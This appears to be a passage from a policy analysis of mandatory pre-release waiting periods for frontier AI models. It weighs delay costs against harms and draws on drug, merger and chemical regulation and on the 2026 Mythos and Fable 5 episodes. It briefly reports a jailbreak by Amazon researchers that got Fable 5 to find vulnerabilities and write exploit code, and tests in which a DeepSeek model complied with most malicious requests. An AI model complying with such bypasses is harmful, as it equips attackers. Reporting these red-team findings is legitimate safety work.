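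American open models were probably also below the threshold. In five of the seven months that a Hugging Face report covered, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (2026). A model with 130 billion parameters would need about 128 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations by the rule of thumb, more than eight times as many as the university's model used. So S. 5616 would have delayed few if any of these releases.

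A definition based on danger could cover much smaller models. Warner's July bill covers any model that someone could modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, and anyone can modify an open model. The university's 8-billion-parameter model might qualify if a few days of training on virology papers made it good enough at those tasks. The university would have trouble proving that its model doesn't qualify, because it can't try every modification a stranger might make.

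### What the figures on Chinese models measure

Opponents of a wait argue that if American open models come out late, or not at all, developers will build on Chinese ones. They often cite figures on how widely developers already use Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that impede domestic open-weight providers as the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese developers.

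The 70% share of derivative models on Hugging Face comes from the show notes of the Trivium China Podcast episode recorded days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, which give no source. The nearest measured figure comes from Stanford University researchers, who found that 63% of *new* fine-tuned models in September 2025 used Chinese base models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. If that share kept rising, 70% is plausible for new models a year later, but it may be too high for all the derivatives on the site, which include years of models built on Meta's Llama.

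A count from South Korea is lower. Of the 1,845 models that developers there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used Chinese base models and 35.9% used American ones, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026). But the Chinese share had risen from 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025.

The figures for OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, are also easy to misread. A study by OpenRouter and a16z found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in the busiest weeks of 2025. By April 2026, Chinese labs handled more than 45% of weekly tokens, according to the Manhattan Institute. The last figure is for labs and the earlier ones are for open models, so they may not be directly comparable.

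*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the claim about enterprises to the investor Paul Kedrosky, who put Chinese open models at more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter. That figure covers only OpenRouter, so it would leave out a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. Token counts also give cheap models more weight than spending would, because customers can afford to use them for bulk work.

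Another popular figure is a16z's claim that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. MacCarthy reports that one of the firm's partners had earlier said there was an "80% chance" that American start-ups were using a Chinese open-source model. If the figure is an altered version of that remark, it came from one investor's estimate, not a survey.

Still, all these measures show a large Chinese share, and those that include earlier figures show it rising quickly. They support the claim that developers have Chinese alternatives if American models are late. They can't show that a waiting period would increase the Chinese share, because that share grew when no American law required a wait.

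### Whether a wait would push developers towards them

Other causes explain much of the growth. Chinese companies publish larger models than American companies do, and they attach fewer conditions. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases. Chinese models are also cheaper. The Korean report put their output costs at about one thirty-fourth of those of comparable top models, and the cost of a full benchmark run at about a quarter.

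American companies have also kept their best weights private without any waiting rule. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they keep "even their trailing models closed". The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to fear of distillation. A developer also earns money from every user of a closed model, whereas anyone with servers can sell access to an open one, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A 30-day wait would not remove either reason for keeping weights private.

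Even the voluntary federal review exempted open-weight models. The White House told American companies on 4 August that it wouldn't test Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption, and Hess describes it as covering American models. The exemption gave American firms a small incentive to publish weights, since doing so avoided the review.

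A compulsory wait could still do harm. It would apply to companies that publish models, such as Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, if their models grew large enough. It could also help China. The start-up that drafts insurance letters would have to wait 90 days if it fine-tuned an American model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but it could sell its product the same day if it fine-tuned a Chinese model that took 2 × 10^25. Although S. 5616 applies to foreign models on the same terms, its threshold would push the start-up towards the Chinese one.

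A waiting period that covers light fine-tuning might lead some companies to build on DeepSeek's models instead of American ones, which could make users less safe. In tests in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Congress could remove most of the incentive to switch by exempting light fine-tuning.

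MacCarthy suggests closing the gap by requiring Hugging Face, GitHub and cloud companies to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. Another article in Just Security proposes standards that would treat open and closed models, American and foreign, alike. S. 5616 puts no such duty on hosts, because they don't develop the models. Part of the burden of such checks would fall on American users of Chinese models, which MacCarthy says include Airbnb and DoorDash. Customers abroad could keep downloading the models from foreign sites.

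### If Beijing restricts its own models

The displacement argument assumes that Chinese weights will stay available. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that meet any of three tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Four Chinese models met the parameter test, including Kimi K3, according to ChinaTalk. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules take effect.

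The ministry began requiring exporters to register at once, before the licensing rules were final. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). According to the same account, the restrictions wouldn't apply to foreigners who use Chinese models over the internet. The licences would therefore affect people who want to download and modify a model, the group the displacement argument is about.

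Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The company had held back a top model earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons, so government pressure may not be the reason this time. Webster thinks Beijing has the power to stop open releases but hasn't decided how to balance openness against security. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop such releases.

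If Beijing adopts the licences, the strongest Chinese open models could face a longer wait than American ones, because no deadline would allow their release without approval. Smaller Chinese models would mostly remain available, and they are enough for many of the lightweight experiments that an industry official described to The Korea Times. But a 10^26 threshold would also exempt small American models from the wait.

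### Open releases after independent tests

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open models and wants them tested before release. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models. The institute proposes that companies claiming this protection commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

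The arrangement would restrain individual releases but could increase their number, since the leading companies currently publish few weights. If a company released the weights of a version of a model it had already sold for six months, a 90-day evaluation of those weights could finish before the scheduled date and add no delay. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the company's secrets. It thinks such models exist, though the range is "narrow".

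The July open letter is the closest thing to a joint position from open-source developers and foundations. Its signatories oppose prohibiting open weights and warn against "premature restrictions" that drive innovation overseas, but the letter doesn't mention review before release. They support evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is hard to reconcile with objecting to a release because of what a model might do once strangers have it.

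Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It opposes a "blanket ban" on open weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, but Amodei has called for compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. At least one open-weight developer has delayed publication for safety work without a law requiring it. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, according to Ding and Anderson.

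## What a wait costs in delayed products

Much of the harm from a waiting period falls on people who never find out about it. A programmer whose current model misses a bug can't tell that a model still under government review would have caught it. Someone harmed by a model that officials approved, however, can complain to a newspaper or a senator. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one, so opponents of a waiting period expect them to be too cautious. This argument doesn't depend on competition with China or any other rival.

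### A break-even rule

A wait is worth having if it prevents more harm than the benefit it withholds. Let *d* be the added delay in days, after subtracting any overlap with the developer's own testing, and *b* the extra benefit that users would have got from the new model each day. Let *q* be the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, *H* the harm it would do, and *f* the chance that a review would find the danger and prevent the harm. The wait pays if

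*q* × *f* × *H* > *b* × *d*.

A danger that the review misses doesn't count on the left, because it does its damage anyway, *d* days later.

On the right, *b* includes only the improvement over models that people can already use. In June 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable but scored 60 on the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models. The best available model scored 56, so users were missing only four points. Index points are hard to convert into money, since four points might not matter to someone writing emails but might matter a great deal to an engineer. The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier, at 161.3.

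The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 million people would use a new model each day, and it is worth 50 cents a day more to each of them than the model they have. Then *b* is $10 million, and a 30-day delay costs $300 million. Suppose also that one model in 100 would cause $100 billion of harm, and that a review would prevent it half the time. The review then prevents $500 million of harm on average, which is $200 million more than the delay costs. If the new model were worth $5 a day in total to each user, and someone counted that full value instead of the extra 50 cents, the delay would seem to cost $3 billion, far more than the harm prevented.

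The next table changes one input at a time.

| Invented input | Starting value | Range | Net value of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 30 days | 21 to 90 days | +$290 million to −$400 million |
| Daily improvement | $10 million | $2 million to $50 million | +$440 million to −$1 billion |
| Chance that the review prevents the harm | 50% | 10% to 90% | −$200 million to +$600 million |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | −$295 million to +$4.7 billion |
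| Size of the harm | $100 billion | $1 billion to $1 trillion | −$295 million to +$4.7 billion |

Doubling *b* or *d* doubles the cost, and doubling *q*, *f* or *H* doubles the harm prevented, so a proportional change in any of them matters equally. The chance and size of a disaster affect the result most because people's estimates of them differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while the waiting periods in the federal proposals differ by a factor of about four. Two people who agree on the cost of a 30-day wait can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about it.

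The smallest harm in the table, $1 billion, is the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. With the other starting values, a review for a disaster of that size prevents $5 million of harm on average, which justifies a wait of half a day. A 30-day wait would be justified only if 60% of models were that dangerous. Supporters of a waiting period therefore need to be concerned about much larger disasters, or think that dangerous models are common.

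An estimate of *b* will be too low if it counts only the first 30 days after launch, when few customers have switched. A 30-day wait delays all later adoption too, so even a year after launch, the product has only as many users as it would have had 30 days earlier without the wait. An estimate can also be too high if it adds up losses company by company. If two developers have equally good models under review, the public is missing only one improvement, which should be counted once.

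### What happened when drug approval became harder

The best-known attempt to measure such losses is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied a 1962 law requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. He estimated that patients lost far more because fewer effective drugs arrived than they saved by not buying useless ones. On balance, he calculated, the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. In his data, companies introduced about 42 wholly new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

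The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also reports that developing a drug took a couple of years before the law and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. But other things changed over the same period, and easy discoveries may have become scarcer, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase the law caused. Economists later tried to isolate the law's effect by using the British drug industry, which worked under different rules, as a control.

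*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) combines the before-and-after evidence with comparisons between America and other countries, and between a drug's FDA-approved uses and the "off-label" uses for which doctors prescribe it without FDA approval. It concludes that the FDA "kills and harms, on net".

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. The 1962 law also required companies to run trials showing that their drugs worked, and Peltzman attributed the fall in innovation to the cost of complying. The NSA wouldn't ask a developer to prove that its model was useful. The 1938 law was much closer to an objection window. The FDA reviewed drugs only for safety, and a company's application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Those reviews took seven months on average in the 1950s and deterred some drugs, yet by the end of the decade new compounds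 were arriving at a record rate.

Peltzman's main comparison was also between lost cures and wasted money. In the break-even rule, that means he weighed a large *b* against a modest *H*, while supporters of an AI window worry about an epidemic or an attack on the power grid. His result can't be carried over to a case where the harm might be thousands of times larger.

*Peltzman Revisited* applies his approach to more recent changes. After regulators made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. The paper finds that this weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, but that the benefits of competition were greater. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 did even more good, because it improved health and helped the whole economy. For vaccines, *b* was enormous because people had no vaccine while they waited, whereas people waiting for the newest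 chatbot still have the previous one.

According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, policymakers have given such calculations an "exceedingly chilly reception". We would expect this if the argument about unseen victims is right. But the essay also acknowledges that nobody can know a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and that people may value them differently.

### How many mergers get a closer look

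American merger law gives regulators a true objection window. Companies planning a large deal notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they can complete the deal. An agency that wants more information can issue a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. That makes the end date hard to predict, as it is when a waiting period starts only once a regulator accepts the notice as complete.

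Congress created the premerger notification system in 1976 because companies often merged before antitrust agencies could examine the deal. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts often could not undo a merger afterwards, even when the government proved it unlawful. The case for reviewing open-weight models before publication is similar, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

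Companies reported 2,006 deals in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agencies issued 41 second requests. That was 2.1% of the deals for which the law allowed one, and the share has stayed between 1.6% and 3% for ten years. So for each deal that gets a closer review, about 47 others also wait. If AI reviews followed this pattern, 47 delays of 30 days would cost about $14 billion at the hypothetical $10 million a day, and the benefit of the one closer review would have to justify that total.

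But the average includes many deals that few people would worry about. The agencies issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, or 21%. Serious cases would probably make up a larger share of the total under a law that covered only the most capable models than under one that also covered products like an insurance company's fine-tuned assistant.

The agencies can also end the wait early, though how often they do so has varied widely under the same law. They granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination in 2016, none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025. An AI law could also let a regulator end waits early. If the regulator cleared 98 of 100 models after ten days and held the other two for the full 30, the total wait would fall from 3,000 days to 1,040. Opponents could fairly answer that officials can quickly stop granting early clearance, as the merger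 agencies had by 2023.

### When 90 days means six months

Until 2016, new chemicals also had an objection window under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). A company notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start manufacturing 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of notices and let the rest go to market without one. In 2016 Congress replaced the objection window with a licensing requirement by amending the act to require a finding on every new chemical before anyone could make it.

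The 90-day period stayed in the law, but few reviews have met it. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), by the auditors who work for Congress, gives these figures for ordinary notices:

| Year the review ended | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
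| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

EPA says its main problem was a shortage of money and staff. Its workload for findings rose about fivefold while its budget stayed roughly level. In June 2022 the division reviewing new chemicals had two human health assessors. Companies caused some of the delay by sending information late, which forced EPA to redo assessments and could add months to a review.

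EPA didn't count these deadlines as missed, because in almost every case the company had agreed to pause the review period. The agreement was voluntary, but a company that needs EPA's permission has little to gain by insisting on a quick answer. An AI developer could face similar pressure even under default release. If the NSA had concerns on day 58 of a 60-day review, the developer might agree to another month rather than receive a damaging recommendation. The limits in the American AI Security Act would be firmer if the law also restricted such agreements.

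The delays have continued. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. By the count of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, 307 of 446 active notices had waited a year or more. There are signs of improvement. Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, reports that 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in the 2025 fiscal year took less than six months on average. But that average leaves out slower cases from the same year, which were still waiting.

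EPA rarely blocked a chemical outright. Of the 2,267 cases it closed between June 2016 and April 2025, it allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them. Companies withdrew 466, and EPA blocked 23, although a court later threw out nine of those orders. Any good the reviews did must therefore have come mostly from restrictions and withdrawals. An AI review might likewise do more by adding safeguards than by blocking models, so counting the models it blocked would be a poor way to estimate *f*.

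Delay can also keep a more dangerous product in use. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace. For *New Chemicals Program* (2025), GAO interviewed a nonrepresentative sample of 19 manufacturers. Sixteen reported delays, and six said the reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Similarly, a new AI model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably than the model people already use. The break-even rule should count the extra harm from keeping the old model in use against waiting.

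Opponents of an AI window can cite EPA as proof that a statutory deadline means little, though the example works best against a licence. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, a regulator with only two qualified testers would allow models to be released unexamined when time ran out, as EPA did with most chemicals before 2016. The shortage would mainly reduce *f*, the chance of preventing harm, rather than increase *d*. Developers would still have waited 30 days or more, with no benefit to the public.

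### Where AI differs from drugs

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine how well frontier models suit approval regulation, which requires experiments and then a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They see difficulties because the product is hard to define and nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the harms. The risks can also spread from one system or user to others, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model. They expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help with some of these problems.

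An objection window avoids some of them, because the developer doesn't have to prove anything before the deadline. But it still needs a definition of the product. A pill has the same ingredients in every bottle, while a developer can update a model every few weeks and a start-up can fine-tune it. Uncertainty about harms also remains, and it affects *q* and *H*, the two inputs that matter most in the break-even rule.

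*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, so companies are evidently willing to develop AI for a market that requires approval. But a device that reads heart scans does only one task, and testers know what a wrong answer looks like. Even *Certified Safe* wants officials to address three urgent priorities and seriously pursue four further steps before they apply approval rules to frontier models.

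The other big difference is that AI products age quickly, while a successful drug can sell for many years. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but none of the 17 later leaders that Epoch AI counts up to June 2026 stayed on top for 100 days. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, barely longer than the 45 days in Warner's September bill.

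How much of that time a company would lose depends on whether its rivals also wait. GPT-5 led for 61 days. A 45-day delay would have cut its lead to 16 days if every other model had kept its date, but the lead would still have lasted 61 days if all its rivals had been delayed by 45 days too. A rule that delays every leading developer equally therefore preserves each one's time in the lead. A company would lose time to rivals that the law exempted, or to rivals that the rule delayed less because they had more of their own testing left.

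A model also stays on sale after it loses the lead, and customers keep using it. Some changes in the lead reflect differences within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that new leaders now arrive sooner but improve less on the model they replace. Each wait would then take up more of a model's time in the lead, but the improvement it kept from users would be smaller.

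The break-even rule leaves out a product's lifespan, because users lose *b* for *d* days whether the product lasts one year or twenty. But lifespan matters to the developer, which has to recover the cost of training before the model is obsolete. If a model earns most of its money in 200 days and its successor arrives on time, a 45-day delay removes more than a fifth of that period, compared with about 1% for a drug that sells for ten years. Investors therefore have more reason to worry about a short wait for AI than for drugs, at least if the wait doesn't also delay the model's successor.

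Defenders of approval rules reply that review can attract customers and investment. Patients can't test a medicine at home, so they may be more willing to take one that an independent agency has checked, and companies may invest more if they expect people to buy. The executives who say American AI will sell only if people trust it are making a similar claim. Review would have to raise the benefit people get from a model by 5% over a 600-day life, through wider use or greater confidence, to make up for a 30-day delay. Over the median seven weeks a model spends at the top, the increase would have to be about 61%. An increase that large seems implausible for a single model, but confidence in the review process could carry over from one model to the next.

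### Models that find software flaws

Delay is most dangerous when the withheld model could protect people. A model like Anthropic's Mythos helps attackers exploit security flaws and helps system owners fix them. If an attacker already has a comparable model, making everyone else wait leaves those flaws unfixed for longer.

In another invented example, companies need 20 days with the model to find and repair their security flaws. Attackers can exploit those flaws as soon as they get the model, or one like it. The table shows how many days attackers have before companies finish the repairs.

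| Release plan | Attackers have to wait for the public release | Attackers get a similar model on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it on day 0 | 20 days | 20 days |
| Everyone gets it on day 30 | 20 days | 40 days |
| Defenders get it on day 0, the public on day 30 | 0 days | 10 days |

If attackers depend on the public release, a blanket 30-day wait only postpones the danger. If they have another source, the wait doubles the danger. Giving defenders early access is better in both cases, and Anthropic did this with its limited release of Mythos. The benefit to defenders is part of *b*, so early access also lowers the cost of making everyone else wait. If defenders accounted for $4 million of the invented $10 million a day, a 30-day delay for other users would cost $180 million instead of $300 million.

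Early access can't reach every defender. A software company may repair its product in 20 days, but a small hospital might not install the update for months. Volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software might not be on the early-access list. Making the list longer would help them but also give attackers more chances to steal access. The NSA would have the model during the review and could report flaws to the affected companies, but as an intelligence agency it might also want to keep some secret for its own use.

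The law would also have to permit early access, which S. 5616 would have treated as deployment. Congress could exempt supervised access for defensive work, but it would then have to decide who qualifies. A developer with hundreds of large customers would have a commercial reason to claim that as many of them as possible qualify.

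## What happened when releases were held back

Governments and developers have held back finished AI models several times since 2023. Each case gives some evidence of what companies, customers and rivals do while a finished model stays off the market, although none was an objection window.

### China's licences of 2023

The longest holds were in China, where companies kept new models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that these approvals were essentially licences and that the period "genuinely slowed things down".

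Part of that wait was spent writing the rules rather than applying them. The American AI Security Act leaves the details to the Commerce Department. If the duty to notify took effect before the department had decided what developers must submit, the first American companies might also wait much longer than 30 days.

Sheehan says the Chinese approvals have since become more like registration. Developers submit their own test results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and give officials accounts and a software connection so they can test the model themselves. Developers have not historically had to hand over the weights. The work takes many staff hours, most of them spent on political content and social issues, because the review extends China's internet censorship to AI. The required tests don't cover cyberattacks, although the CAC recently made MiniMax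 add safeguards against writing malicious code as part of a separate campaign.

Chinese developers already have to satisfy an official before release, so American firms would not be the only ones waiting. In 2023, Chinese developers waited at least as long as the 90-day review in S. 5616. MacCarthy thinks Beijing could easily adapt its content review to restrict models for safety reasons.

This helps supporters of an American window less than it might seem to, because the measured American lead already includes any time that Chinese companies now spend on filings. A new American wait would shrink that lead, as the earlier formula predicts. Only a new Chinese delay, such as the cyber tests that Sheehan expects, would offset it. The existing process doesn't seem to slow Chinese companies much either, since ten of them launched 16 models in September 2026, though individual filings could still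 be slow because several can be under review at once.

The 2023 holds might also show how a delay affects a country's position. Epoch AI measured its widest gap between the United States and China, 14 months, in May 2024. The holds may have contributed to it, but so may the American chip restrictions that began in 2022, and GPT-4 was an unusually large advance. Chinese labs later recovered most of the lost ground, so a single hold of three to six months evidently did no permanent damage. But they were behind and could make up time by copying the leader, which would be harder for an American developer that lost its lead.

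### Nine weeks without Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release it to the public. GZERO Media pointed out that no law required this. Apple, Google and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among those that got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually joined them, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

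About two weeks after the announcement, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access, while some unauthorised users had reportedly gained it. Both problems weaken the case for giving defenders a head start.

The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but it has much stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

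The gap between the two dates was 63 days, three more than the longest single review under the American AI Security Act. A 60-day review that started on 7 April would have ended on 6 June without causing any delay. But Fable 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview, and if it had needed its own review, how much of that review fell within the 63 days would have depended on when Anthropic finished the model.

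Chinese labs did not catch up during those nine weeks. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as American models released in February and March, and that the company estimated it was three to six months behind the frontier. Anthropic was still developing its models, so the hold tested only the effect of delaying public release.

### How Washington switched off Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other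 models stayed available.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one so broad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Bloomberg's account as cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

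The Commerce Department required a licence for every foreign person, including those in allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this requirement. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

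Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. A user in Toronto sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

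Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is unconvinced by an argument Commerce might make in response, that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. The rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the compiled form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

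The directive amounted to a licence requirement with no deadline, imposed after release. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because officials could vet its users. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

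### What the 18 days achieved

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

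If those tests are right, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used one of the other models throughout. In the break-even rule, *H* is only the harm the withheld model would add. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

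The suspension led to one change, a new Anthropic classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers). Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

This case also weakens the argument for a window. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Either they missed the Amazon technique or they thought it too minor. A compulsory review by the same people might have had the same result. That lowers *f*, the chance that a review finds a danger in time.

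The episode also supports the case for checking open-weight models before publication, since a letter like this can't be used to recall them afterward. The export regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, which would fit published weights better than it fits Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and the request from Washington

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. It had planned a wide release. At the government's request, it began with a preview for selected partners instead, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each one.

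OpenAI objected to this process becoming the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It agreed to the preview as the fastest route to general availability. That followed in July, so the hold lasted five weeks at most.

OpenAI's cooperation is poor evidence that voluntary testing is enough. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government remove a competitor's best product from the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary process. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by ChinaTalk, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

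### Revenue and rivals

The Fable 5 suspension and most of the Mythos Preview hold fell in the second quarter of 2026. Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% that quarter, to $11.56 billion. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.96 billion and Fable 5 was back on sale.

Nobody has separated the suspension's effect on the slowdown from other possible causes. Opponents of a wait could argue that customers who lost the model in June signed up with a competitor in July. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi gives other reasons: users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, people may use AI less in summer, and Fable 5 put off some customers because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to help it detect misuse.

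A rough upper limit on Anthropic's immediate loss is $2.3 billion, about what it earned from all its products in 18 average days of the second quarter. The suspension probably cost it much less, since the older models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. The figure leaves out later losses from customers who lost confidence and bought less. In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic warned that similar orders could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

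Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who had to go back to older models until it returned in July. The version they got back was slightly different. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before.

Chinese companies took advantage of the suspension. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal". Its shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, though it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the suspension and how much to the new model. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese that week, when Fable 5 had been unavailable for only two days. Some demand may also have gone to another American company, since Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might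 turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences.

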